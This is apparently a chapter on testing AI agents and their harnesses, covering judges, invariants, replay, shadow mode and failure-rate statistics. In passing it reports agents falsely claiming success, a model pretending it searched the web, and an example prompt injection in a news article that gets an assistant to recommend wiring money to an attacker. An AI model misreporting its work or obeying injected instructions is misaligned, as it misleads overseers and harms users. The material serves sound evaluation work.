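A score of 8 suggests that a divergence deserves attention, but the tester still has to find its cause. Egashira and colleagues developed a more exact way to do this while improving the specifications for their benchmark. They asked coding agents to write programs and tests from a draft specification, then had a model attribute each failure to the new program, the new test, the specification or the test environment, or answer "unknown".

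Their instructions distinguish a specification that omits something from one that is wrong. To call a specification contradictory, the model must quote a sentence that conflicts with the expected behaviour and run the failing case on the original program. An automatic check rejects the verdict if the quotation doesn't appear word for word in the specification. If the specification is vague or doesn't cover the expected behaviour, the model must call it underspecified. If the most natural reading leads to the right behaviour, the program or test is at fault, even if the specification never states that behaviour. Egashira and colleagues repeatedly revised the specifications until specification faults accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures of generated tests.

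The benchmark treats the original program's behaviour as correct, so it has no category for errors in that program. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that the specifications and tests therefore inherit its bugs. In 20 cases, the specification required an error message to name a particular line of the original source code, and they had to remove this requirement by hand. A tester can't assume that an ordinary reference is correct, and so needs an additional category for errors in the reference.

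| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | it breaks a stated rule | the chat interface shows "HelHel" | repair it and keep the scenario as a fixture |
| Reference | it breaks a stated rule or lacks a feature | DejaVu cannot apply the one-hour limit | repair it or leave out such scenarios |
| Test | the programs received different inputs, or the comparison altered the results | the export puts events at the wrong times | repair the test and repeat the runs |
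| Silent specification | no stated rule settles the case | event 4 arrives but event 3 never does | decide what should happen and write it down |
| Wrong specification | a stated rule conflicts with what the developer intends | a generated rule forbids duplicate items in an exchange, but the shop allows them | correct the rule |

It makes sense to rule out the test first, because this takes little effort. The tester can run two copies of the same program through the whole procedure. Any difference between them must come from the test itself or from something uncontrolled, such as the clock. If the copies agree, the tester can then look for a sentence in the specification that settles the case. If neither the tested program nor the reference implementation matches that sentence, both may need repair, or the sentence may be out of date.

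In practice, specifications are likely to leave some behavior undefined. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their detailed specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, tests written from it failed three times as often because of missing or ambiguous information. Singha and colleagues discarded divergences that a standard permits because they could not report them as bugs. A team that writes its own specification should probably keep such divergences, because each one shows a decision that is missing from the specification and that two programmers made differently.

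A comparison exposes a gap in the specification only if the two programs fill it differently. Kumar and Jha describe an imaginary assistant that drafts emails for a financial firm and reads news articles. An attacker plants an instruction in an article, and the assistant adds a recommendation to wire money to the attacker's account. The developers could have written a rule allowing news to inform summaries but not recommendations for action, but they didn't. A second harness built from the same specification would probably also let the draft through, so the comparison would show no difference.

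## Judging a run when no exact reference exists

A reference implementation can predict a harness's exact result when the model's replies are scripted, because only one result is right. When a real model chooses the steps, many results may be right. A tester could run a second agent on the same task, but a difference between the two agents' results wouldn't show that either was wrong.

### Why a second agent is not a reference

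In the imaginary online shop, the agent may refund an order only within 30 days of delivery. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4502, a $40 toaster that arrived ten days ago. One agent looks up the order by its number, sees the delivery date and issues the refund. Another lists all the customer's orders, finds the toaster, asks the customer to confirm and then issues the same refund. Both agents handled the request correctly, although they made different calls.

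An agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail it in another, so even an exact copy of the agent would be an unreliable reference for it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each task in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its runs on the shop tasks. It completed 92% of those tasks at least once, but only 58% in all four runs.

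Giving two agents the same model doesn't make them behave alike either. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 recorded runs on SWE-bench, where agents fix real issues in software projects. The runs came from 126 pairings of a model with a framework, their word for the tools and workflow around the model. They compared how much behaviour, such as the share of actions that edit code, varied between frameworks using the same model and between models using the same framework. The framework explained more of the variation in 44 of 63 comparisons.

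Long exploratory runs were the exception, with the model explaining more than the framework in 12 of 18 comparisons. These runs typically last 44 turns, and the agent reads code throughout instead of mainly at the start. The comparison is not quite symmetrical, since the framework figures come from three models and the model figures from a single framework. A framework also combines prompts, tools and settings, so the results don't show which of these matters.

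The same data suggest that a tester can't judge a run by surface features such as its error count or length. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to fix the issue in 47 pairings and less likely in 48. An agent that repeatedly edits and tests its code may produce many errors before it reaches a good repair. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 of 119 pairings, but difficult issues probably make runs both longer and less successful, so length is a poor test of any one run.

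### Invariants on actions

The strictest substitute for a reference is a set of invariants on the agent's actions, because one violation is enough to fail the run. For the toaster, there might be three:

- The agent issues a refund only after a lookup shows that the order belongs to the customer and arrived within the last 30 days.
- The agent refunds the order at most once, and for no more than $40.
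- The agent tells the customer that the refund went through only if the refund tool reported success.

Both agents described above satisfy all three. A program can check the first two from the log of tool calls. For the order of steps, it checks that

refund(4502) at step *t* ⇒ lookup(4502) at some step *s* < *t*,

and then reads the owner and delivery date in the lookup's result. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often inspect such logs when debugging, but rarely turn what they look for into automated tests.

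Cao and colleagues define four invariants for customer-service agents. The third compares the agent's words with its actions. The others require that actions follow the policy, that statements about the policy are accurate, and that the agent reports data as the tools returned them.

An agent that refuses every refund satisfies all three rules for the toaster, so the tester also needs to check that the customer gets the money.

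An invariant also can't use facts missing from the log. Suppose the customer's bank has already returned the $40 after a dispute, but the order tool doesn't show this. If the agent then refunds the order, the customer gets the money twice, and the log looks normal. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes 60 risky cases in which the model could not see the deciding fact. Each model tested broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. To catch such violations, the check has to read the shop's records as well as the log.

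### Comparing end states

A tester can also ignore the agent's steps and compare the records before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) did this for 224 tasks in the workplace services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents worked on copies of the services, and every run of a given task started from the same state. The copies are a kind of reference implementation, and Pysklo and colleagues tested them against the real services.

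Agent-Diff saves the database before and after each run and sorts the differences into three groups:

- added = records that exist only afterwards
- deleted = records that existed only before
- modified = records with the same identifier but different contents.

Each task lists the changes it requires. Any other change fails the task, unless it affects only fields the tester has chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. An agent that does this but also deletes a third file scores zero.

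For the toaster, the required changes are one new $40 refund for order 4502 and a new status on that order. The two agents pass despite their different steps. An agent that refunds the order twice fails, as does one that only claims to have issued the refund. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar false claim in Agent-Diff when it had no documentation for Box. It tried to organise some files with the wrong part of the interface, failed, and reported success.

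Pysklo and colleagues chose not to check for an expected sequence of calls, partly because a matching sequence doesn't confirm that the records changed as intended. They ran each task three times under each of three conditions. Without documentation, the nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks.

However, an agent can reach the correct end state despite taking a forbidden step, as happened in many of the runs where AgenTest exposed a bug. It might refund a toaster without checking whose order it is, or promise the money by tomorrow when the shop takes five days to issue refunds.

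Cao and colleagues call such runs corrupt successes, and report that between 27% and 78% of the successes in τ-bench were of this kind. This is strong evidence that the problem is common, but the exact share is uncertain. GPT-5 identified the violations, including those in its own runs, and the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand. The count also includes milder faults, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered.

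End-state comparison can also be too strict, for example if the customer happily accepts store credit and the tester didn't list that outcome.

### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes the tester doesn't know the right end state but does know how two results should relate. A rule that describes this relationship is called a metamorphic relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling should not change the label, whatever the right label is.

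Agents rarely write the same reply twice, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to end states. If *E*(*x*) is the end state after request *x*, then

*x*₂ rewords *x*₁ ⇒ *E*(*x*₁) = *E*(*x*₂).

For the toaster, the tester could change "Please refund order 4502" to "I'd like my money back for order 4502". Another relation is that the position of irrelevant records should not affect the result. If the order tool lists the toaster last instead of first among the customer's three orders, the agent should still refund only the toaster. A relation can also require the result to change. If the tester moves the delivery date from 10 days ago to 40 days ago, the agent must not issue the refund.

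These relations miss consistent mistakes. An agent that always refunds the full price plus $5 passes both the rewording and reordering tests. Changing the date doesn't expose this fault either, since the agent may correctly refuse the late request. A careless rewording can also cause a false alarm by changing the request. For example, "I want to return the toaster" might mean that the customer wants a replacement.

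Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent issues the right refund in 90% of its runs and does nothing in the others. Two runs of exactly the same request then disagree with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

A single difference in outcome between two wordings therefore proves very little. The tester has to run each wording many times and compare how often the refund goes through.

### A model as judge

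None of these checks can easily determine whether the agent explained the refund clearly and truthfully. A language model can read the reply and give a verdict, but this is the loosest of the four checks. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* notes that "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it. In just over half of the 83 studies it reviewed, the oracle had no specification to rely on. A judge that has the shop's refund policy can cite the sentence the agent violated instead of relying on assumptions about what shops normally do.

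The judge also needs to see what the agent did during the run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs, where it saw exactly the same text, just as often.

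Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the false alarms:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

The result was zero for the four invisible faults. The judge flagged 84% of the runs with faults that led to a wrong outcome, but its paired discrimination for those faults was only 0.39.

Showing the judge the whole log helps only if the judge can follow it. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 samples of coding agents' work. Model judges agreed well with them on narrow questions, such as ones about file reading, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

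Agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a rule-based check with a model judge on whether evidence from the tools supported an agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the check accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so two unrelated checkers with these rates would agree on about

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75%

of the runs, mostly by rejecting the same answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

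A judge that detects faults is useless if nothing acts on its verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 defects in them. The judge did detect such faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or with the customer's confirmation.

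The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. Testers can avoid some of these problems by using code instead of a judge for most checks, as AgenTest does.

### LogicHunter

A judge can also gather its own evidence. In *LOGICHUNTER*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) built such a judge to test LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three code libraries for building agents. It judges failed tests of the libraries' code rather than conversations, but the difficulty is similar. An error may mean that a function is faulty or that it correctly rejected a bad input, and many faults raise no error at all.

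LogicHunter collects each function's specification, including its documentation and accepted input types, along with examples of how real projects call the function. A language model uses these to write a working test, then produces variants with valid but extreme inputs. Each variant contains a probe, which is an assertion about what the function should do. A failed probe doesn't prove that a bug exists, because the model's assertion may be wrong.

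Long and colleagues generated about 40,000 tests for the three libraries. LogicHunter discarded tests that passed, merged failures that appeared to share a cause, and removed errors that came from the test's own code. About 3,300 failures remained.

The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, can search the source code, read documentation and run code of its own. It must investigate for several rounds before deciding whether the failure is a bug or something less serious, such as an awkward design or a test that misuses the function. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate sessions of the judge all classify the failure as a bug.

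One bug was in a part of LlamaIndex that stores relations between items. A test added the same relation twice and checked that the store held one copy, but it held two. The documentation didn't make clear whether the store should keep duplicates, so the judge read the source code and found a step meant to reject them. The program stored each relation as a list but looked for it as a tuple, another kind of sequence in Python. Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal, so the step never found a duplicate. The judge concluded this was a bug, and the developers soon fixed it.

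LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Thirty-two of the 40 raised no error, so a tool that detects only crashes would have missed them. The four other test generators that Long and colleagues tried reported no bugs.

Long and colleagues compared LogicHunter's judge with passive judges, which see the test and the error but can't investigate. They tested the judges on 1,000 failures that two developers had labelled by hand, of which only 28 were real bugs, and on 31 bugs that developers had already fixed. The percentages are averages over five runs.

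| Judge | Precision | Share of the 28 bugs found | Share of the 31 known bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicHunter, with GPT-5-mini | 91.17% | 72.14% | 60.65% |
| Passive, with GPT-5.2 | 29.27% | 59.29% | 70.32% |
| Passive, with GPT-5-mini | 12.40% | 94.64% | 93.55% |

Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real:

precision = real bugs reported ÷ (real bugs reported + false alarms).

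Precision determines how many reports a developer has to read for each real bug. With LogicHunter, that number is about 1.1, compared with 3.4 for the best passive judge. But precision doesn't account for bugs that the judge misses. A judge that reported only the most obvious of the 28 bugs would have a precision of 100% despite missing the other 27.

Recall, the share of bugs found, accounts for missed bugs and often falls as precision rises. When Long and colleagues dropped the rule that four sessions must agree, recall rose from 71% to 86%, but precision fell from 91% to 67%. LogicHunter also found fewer of the 31 known bugs than either passive judge in the table. Long and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it requires stronger evidence, which is hard to obtain when a bug involves outside services or many steps.

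LogicHunter discards every passing test before the judging step, so the 1,000 failures behind these recall figures don't include faults that no probe detected. Nobody knows how many such faults remain in the three libraries.

### Comparing two agents that vary

To find out which of two agents is better, a tester has to compare how often they succeed, and chance can easily distort that comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single scores from two identical systems. A standard significance test found a significant difference in up to 26% of the comparisons, when it should have done so in about 5%. Using the test this way assumes that a single score is typical of its system, but another run could have given a different score.

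Suppose that two agents have true success rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂. If every run is independent, the number of runs needed for each agent is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value of *z*₁ sets the risk of reporting a difference between equally good agents, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of *z*₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For success rates of 90% and 85%, this gives

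*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680.

The tester therefore needs about 680 runs of each agent. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 runs of each, but telling 90% from 88% takes more than 3,800. Ruling out rare failures requires a separate calculation.

Running 68 tasks ten times each gives less information than running 680 different tasks, because repeated runs of one task are not independent. If a task is too hard for the agent, the agent will probably fail all ten times, and the later failures reveal little about how it would do on other tasks. GPT-5's results on τ-bench show this pattern. If every run had an independent 79% chance of success, GPT-5 would have completed about 39% of the shop tasks in all four runs and failed only 0.2% of them every time. It actually completed 58% in all four runs and failed 8% every time.

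A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the repeats are worth. For *k* tasks with *m* runs each, it is

effective runs = *km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical results. If *ρ* is 0.4, which is roughly in line with GPT-5's results, the 680 runs are worth only about 148. Even an unlimited number of repeats of the same 68 tasks would be worth no more than 170, so the tester needs more tasks.

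Repeated runs are much more useful if the tester only wants to know which agent does better on a fixed set of tasks. Because both agents run the same tasks, the remaining uncertainty comes from how each agent's score varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for an agent's score on a whole benchmark. At the same significance level and power as before, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete runs for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

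Many published improvements are about this small. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collects the gains that nine papers reported for methods that automatically improve agents. The median gain was 3.4 points, and a quarter of the gains were 1.2 points or less. Depending on the benchmark, confirming a 3.4-point gain would take 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, and confirming a 1.2-point gain would take 33 to 181. Each run has to repeat the whole improvement process, because the same method can produce a better agent one time than the next.

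## Comparing a new version with the one in use

Developers who are about to release a new version of an agent usually want to know what will change for the people who already use it. The current version can serve as the reference, which takes far less work than writing an independent one. There are three ways to use it:

- Recorded baselines: the tester runs the old version on fixed scenarios, saves what it does, and checks that the new version does the same.
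- Replay: the tester takes sessions that people had with the old version and feeds their messages and tool results to the new one.
- Shadow mode: the new version receives live requests alongside the old one, but only the old version's replies and actions take effect.

All three detect change, not error, so a faulty new version can pass and a corrected one can fail.

| | New version does the same | New version does something else |
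|---|---|---|
| Old version was right | passes | fails: a new fault, or an acceptable variation |
| Old version was wrong | passes, and the fault remains | fails: a repair, or a different fault |

A person or another oracle therefore has to judge each difference, and faults that both versions share need a separate check.

### Recording a harness before changing it

Joshi used recorded baselines on the Crewroom harness. They are meant to let a developer reorganise the code that runs a turn without changing what it does. The developer records everything observable, moves some code, runs the scenarios again, and undoes the move if even one byte differs. Joshi has built and tested the recordings but has not yet used them to reorganise any code.

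Crewroom can run its engine directly or as a separate process that exchanges messages with the window through a pipe, a channel between two programs. The recordings cover both ways of running the engine.

| Group | Size | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fault scripts | 150 scripts, 187 runs | every event and request, the saved transcript, any error |
| Scenarios, engine run directly | 65 | requests, transcript, tool results, text in the terminal |
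| Scenarios, through the pipe | 41 of the same 65 | the same, plus the messages exchanged |
| Further situations, through the pipe | 40 | every message, the saved records, the exit code |

Crewroom supports four routes to a provider, each with its own message format. Some fault scripts run on more than one route, which brings the total to 187 runs. Joshi recommends testing every failure on every format, which would take 600 runs, and concedes that Crewroom does not do this.

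To make runs comparable, the fault tests use a virtual clock, one time zone and an empty temporary folder, and set every random number to one half. In the 65 scenarios, a normaliser replaces file paths, identifiers and times. The whole set takes about four minutes to run.

Joshi also planted changes in the code to check whether the recordings would detect them, as in mutation testing. One change lowered a retry setting from four to three. Another swapped the results of two tools that had run in parallel, which made 20 comparisons fail. The recordings detected all six changes that Joshi describes, but six hand-picked changes give little indication of how many others would go undetected.

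Baselines are also useless if nobody runs them. Crewroom's default test run covered only the direct engine. When Joshi finally ran every scenario both ways, 32 baselines and six test files for the pipe were failing, although every check in the default run had passed. A failing baseline may mean the behaviour has changed or the recording is out of date, so someone has to look at each failure.

The tests still compare each way of running the engine with its own baseline. If the pipe had always dropped part of a tool result, its baseline would lack that part too, and both sets of tests would pass. Another 24 scenarios cannot run through the pipe, so the tests don't cover how it behaves in those situations.

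### Faults that a recording preserves

All the baselines matched on a version of Crewroom that had serious faults. Joshi checked the same version against 30 written requirements. It met 11 and failed 14, and the other five went untested. In one run, Crewroom reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command ran to the end and held up the turn for 45 seconds. In another test, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom reported that it had aborted the command, but the command still finished its work in all three runs.

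A baseline cannot expose faults like these, or the false stop time that Joshi found with the fault relay. When a provider is overloaded, a ten-minute deadline and a maximum of five waiting periods both apply. Crewroom sent 18 requests in six groups of three and used up its waiting periods before the deadline, but the status line based its stop time on the deadline alone.

At first, Joshi saw the false time only in a log, so users might never have seen it. A second test used a scripted provider and drew the status line with Crewroom's own display code. The line was present for about 230 of the 244 seconds, and each run ended at least five minutes before the stop time the line gave. The relay exposed the fault because Joshi could compare the result with a written rule that the stop time on the screen must be the real one.

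Joshi tested their own product, wrote the requirements and scored the results alone. The application, scripts and recordings are not public. Of the 34 runs behind the relay, 28 reached a real model, and all 28 used the same small one. A developer has little reason to invent faults in their own product, so the 14 failures are more convincing than the evidence that the recordings catch changes.

### When the candidate leaves the recording

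Replaying a recorded session works only while the new version, the candidate, does what the old one did. Suppose a customer in the recording asked the online shop's agent to refund order 4502, a $40 toaster. The old version looked up the order and issued the refund, and the customer then asked how long the money would take to arrive.

The new version makes the same lookup as the old one, so the tester can return the recorded result. The new version then asks whether the customer wants the refund on the card or as store credit. The old version never asked this, so the recording contains no answer, and the customer's next recorded message makes no sense as a reply. Shadow mode has the same problem, because the customer sees only the old version's messages and cannot answer the new version's question.

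The tester can stop there. A person or a model can still judge whether the question was a sensible one, but nobody finds out whether the candidate would have issued the right refund afterwards. Long sessions suffer most. If the candidate has a 10% chance of departing from the recording at each step, the chance that it is still following after 20 steps is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Faults that appear late in a session would therefore rarely come up. The tester can reach them by starting the candidate at several points in the recording, each time with the old version's history up to that point. But then the candidate never deals with the results of its own earlier choices.

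Alternatively, the tester can simulate the rest of the session. A language model plays the customer and asks for the refund on the card, and a fake refund tool reports success. The session is then complete, but part of it is invented. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, warn against using a recording of a person's actions to infer responses the person never gave. It is safer to try each plausible answer, including store credit and no reply at all, and check that the candidate handles them all, because the tester then doesn't have to assume which one the customer would have chosen.

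A third option is to give the candidate read-only access to the shop's real records. This helps if the candidate looks up something the old version never did, such as whether the customer's bank has already returned the $40, but it doesn't answer the question about store credit.

The timing of those lookups can distort the comparison. In shadow mode, the old version may already have issued the refund, so the candidate finds a refunded order and correctly does nothing. In a replay a month later, the toaster is past the 30-day limit. If the shop kept a copy of the records from the start of the session, using it avoids both problems. Read-only access also blocks the refund, so anything the candidate does next is a response to a failed refund.

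### OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a candidate model write only the next reply. A second model then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool.

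Because the second model judges each reply directly, this method can find faults that the old and new models share. Williams and colleagues used it to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release, then compared the predictions with what happened. Their baseline was OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that have made earlier models misbehave.

When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, and the usual test in 54%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the figure for replay was 84%. The predicted frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

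Replay did not predict GPT-5.4's behavior better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency had changed by at least half. It is therefore mostly useful for showing where a new model differs. Williams and colleagues fixed these predictions before they looked at the outcomes, but they had adjusted the method after the model's release. The results for earlier models were all retrospective.

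The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The results should have matched its real behaviour, so any difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software that generated the test replies differed from the software that serves users, and have since corrected the difference.

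Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the samples in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

### Privacy and rare failures

OpenAI analysed only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only aggregate results. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, employees, and traffic from Codex and the API. They left out conversations with attached files because of technical limits. These exclusions protect users, but they also remove much of the traffic in which a model is likely to act as an agent.

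Outside researchers cannot repeat the test on private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. With 100,000 of these conversations, replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons (guessing would get 50% right). The predicted frequencies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

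Even a large replay can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Searching for signs of trouble can make better use of a reviewer's time than random sampling. In a separate project, OpenAI had models search past conversations for ones where the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. This kind of search also finds faults in the version already in use, which a comparison of two versions would miss.

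### Replaying sessions full of tool calls

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and many depend on files or services that have since changed. Huo and colleagues say that agent developers still lack replay tools deterministic enough for regression testing.

Williams and colleagues tried to fill this gap with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They combined simulation with read-only access. When the candidate, GPT-5.5, called a tool, GPT-5.4 supplied the result with the help of four sources:

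- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only versions of network services.

Another model based on GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the results were. It received a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. The figure would be 50% if the two continuations were indistinguishable.

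This is a strong result against one judge, but Williams and colleagues had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. A realistic simulated result can also be false. The simulator might report that a remote service accepted a request that the real service would have rejected, and the candidate would then continue as if the request had succeeded.

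### Shadow mode on live traffic

Shadow mode tests the candidate on copies of live requests instead of old data. The candidate runs in parallel with the current version, and the developer compares their outputs, but users see only the current version's. *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends shadow mode as the last of four layers of agent testing, after tests of single components, their connections and whole tasks. The main drawback is having to run the model twice for each request.

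Withholding a candidate agent's reply doesn't stop its tools from running. If both versions can issue refunds, the customer with the toaster could get two refunds, $80 in total. The developer therefore has to block or simulate every action of the candidate that changes something, which brings back the problem of the missing answers.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used shadow mode for a simpler, read-only component, a monitor for an agent system that sends out regular digests and analyses. The monitor, which Wu calls an observer, looks for errors that the system has turned into believable text. In one past incident, the system received an error page and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". Five fixed rules check each text, and a language model examines it further only if a rule raises an alarm. In shadow mode, alarms appeared in a report but did not affect quality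 scores or alert anyone.

On the observer's first run, before the official trial began, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star rating that about ten sources share. This false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the observer then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, without raising another alarm.

Wu had decided before looking at these results that a trial without alarms would be enough to activate the observer. It raised no alarms in the next 12 recorded days either. Its precision over this period is

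0 ÷ (0 + 0),

which is undefined, and Wu reports it that way instead of claiming 100%.

The observer raised no alarms, so it would not have flooded anyone with false ones. But there may have been no errors to find, or it may have failed to find them. In tests on stored examples, it had caught all six texts with known kinds of error and raised no alarm on four sound ones, but it had missed all four texts with new kinds of error. Also, 16 of the 24 past incidents that Wu examined had left no trace in any text that users received, so no monitor of this kind could have detected them.

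On 18 August, Wu read one of the system's nightly texts and found an invented credibility label and too high a rating for a social media source. The observer was active but had missed both errors. Wu added a sixth rule the same day. Wu built both the observer and the system it monitors, so nobody independent has checked how many other errors got through.

Shadow mode also doesn't test whatever it suppresses. Before activating the observer, Wu discovered that its program never loaded the file with the setting that turns alarms on. After Wu fixed this, the alarms still had no effect on the first day because they arrived after the scoring step had assembled its input. The report still stated that they affected the score. Neither fault could have shown up during the 26 days, because alarms were not supposed to have any effect then.

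A developer can test those effects by releasing the new version to a few users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version immediately if results get worse. A real customer can then answer the new version's question about store credit, but the new version could also mishandle that customer's refund.

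## What a clean test result supports

Suppose the developer of the online shop's refund agent runs it through thousands of generated scenarios and finds no failure. To conclude that the agent is safe to deploy, the developer needs four premises:

1. The scenarios match real use, both in kind and in frequency.
2. The oracle notices a failure when one happens.
3. The agent acts in use as it did under test.
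4. The developer made enough runs for a failure that matters to show up.

Even if all four hold, they show only that failures are rare. Whether that makes the agent safe depends on how much harm each failure does. A shop can easily absorb one wrong $40 refund in 10,000 sessions, but an agent that deleted the customer database at the same rate could put it out of business.

Running more of the same tests strengthens only the fourth premise, which is also the easiest to quantify.

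### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* runs all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would give a clean series only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

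*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. If the true rate were above that limit, 30,000 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the limit.

An imperfect oracle raises the number. If it notices a share *s* of the failures, and does so at random, the limit becomes

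*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*sn*).

| Clean runs | Oracle notices every failure | Oracle notices half | Oracle notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Running a harness with a scripted model 30,000 times is practical. Joshi's recordings take about four minutes for some 330 runs, so 30,000 would take about six hours. Testing a whole agent is more expensive. SpecOps tests cost $0.73 each, so 30,000 would cost about $22,000.

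The runs also have to be independent, so 300 scenarios run 100 times each don't count as 30,000.

If a run fails and the developer repairs the fault, the earlier runs tested a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. In their view, testing can give confidence in the repair only if the new version runs for a long time without a failure. A developer who fixes a fault found on run 29,000 can't make another thousand runs and count all 30,000 as evidence for the repaired program.

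Small suites support very little by this standard. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor stopped all nine attacks in their handwritten suite, but they calculate that this is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 29.9%. Their generated suite, which had about 200 attacks and no misses, lowers the limit to 1.8%. (They use the Wilson interval, which gives results close but not identical to 3 ÷ *n*.) They also tried the monitor on a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a malicious instruction planted in its input. The model reached a forbidden state in six of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. The result with the monitor is still consistent with a true rate of up to 24.2%.

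### Failure rates too low to measure

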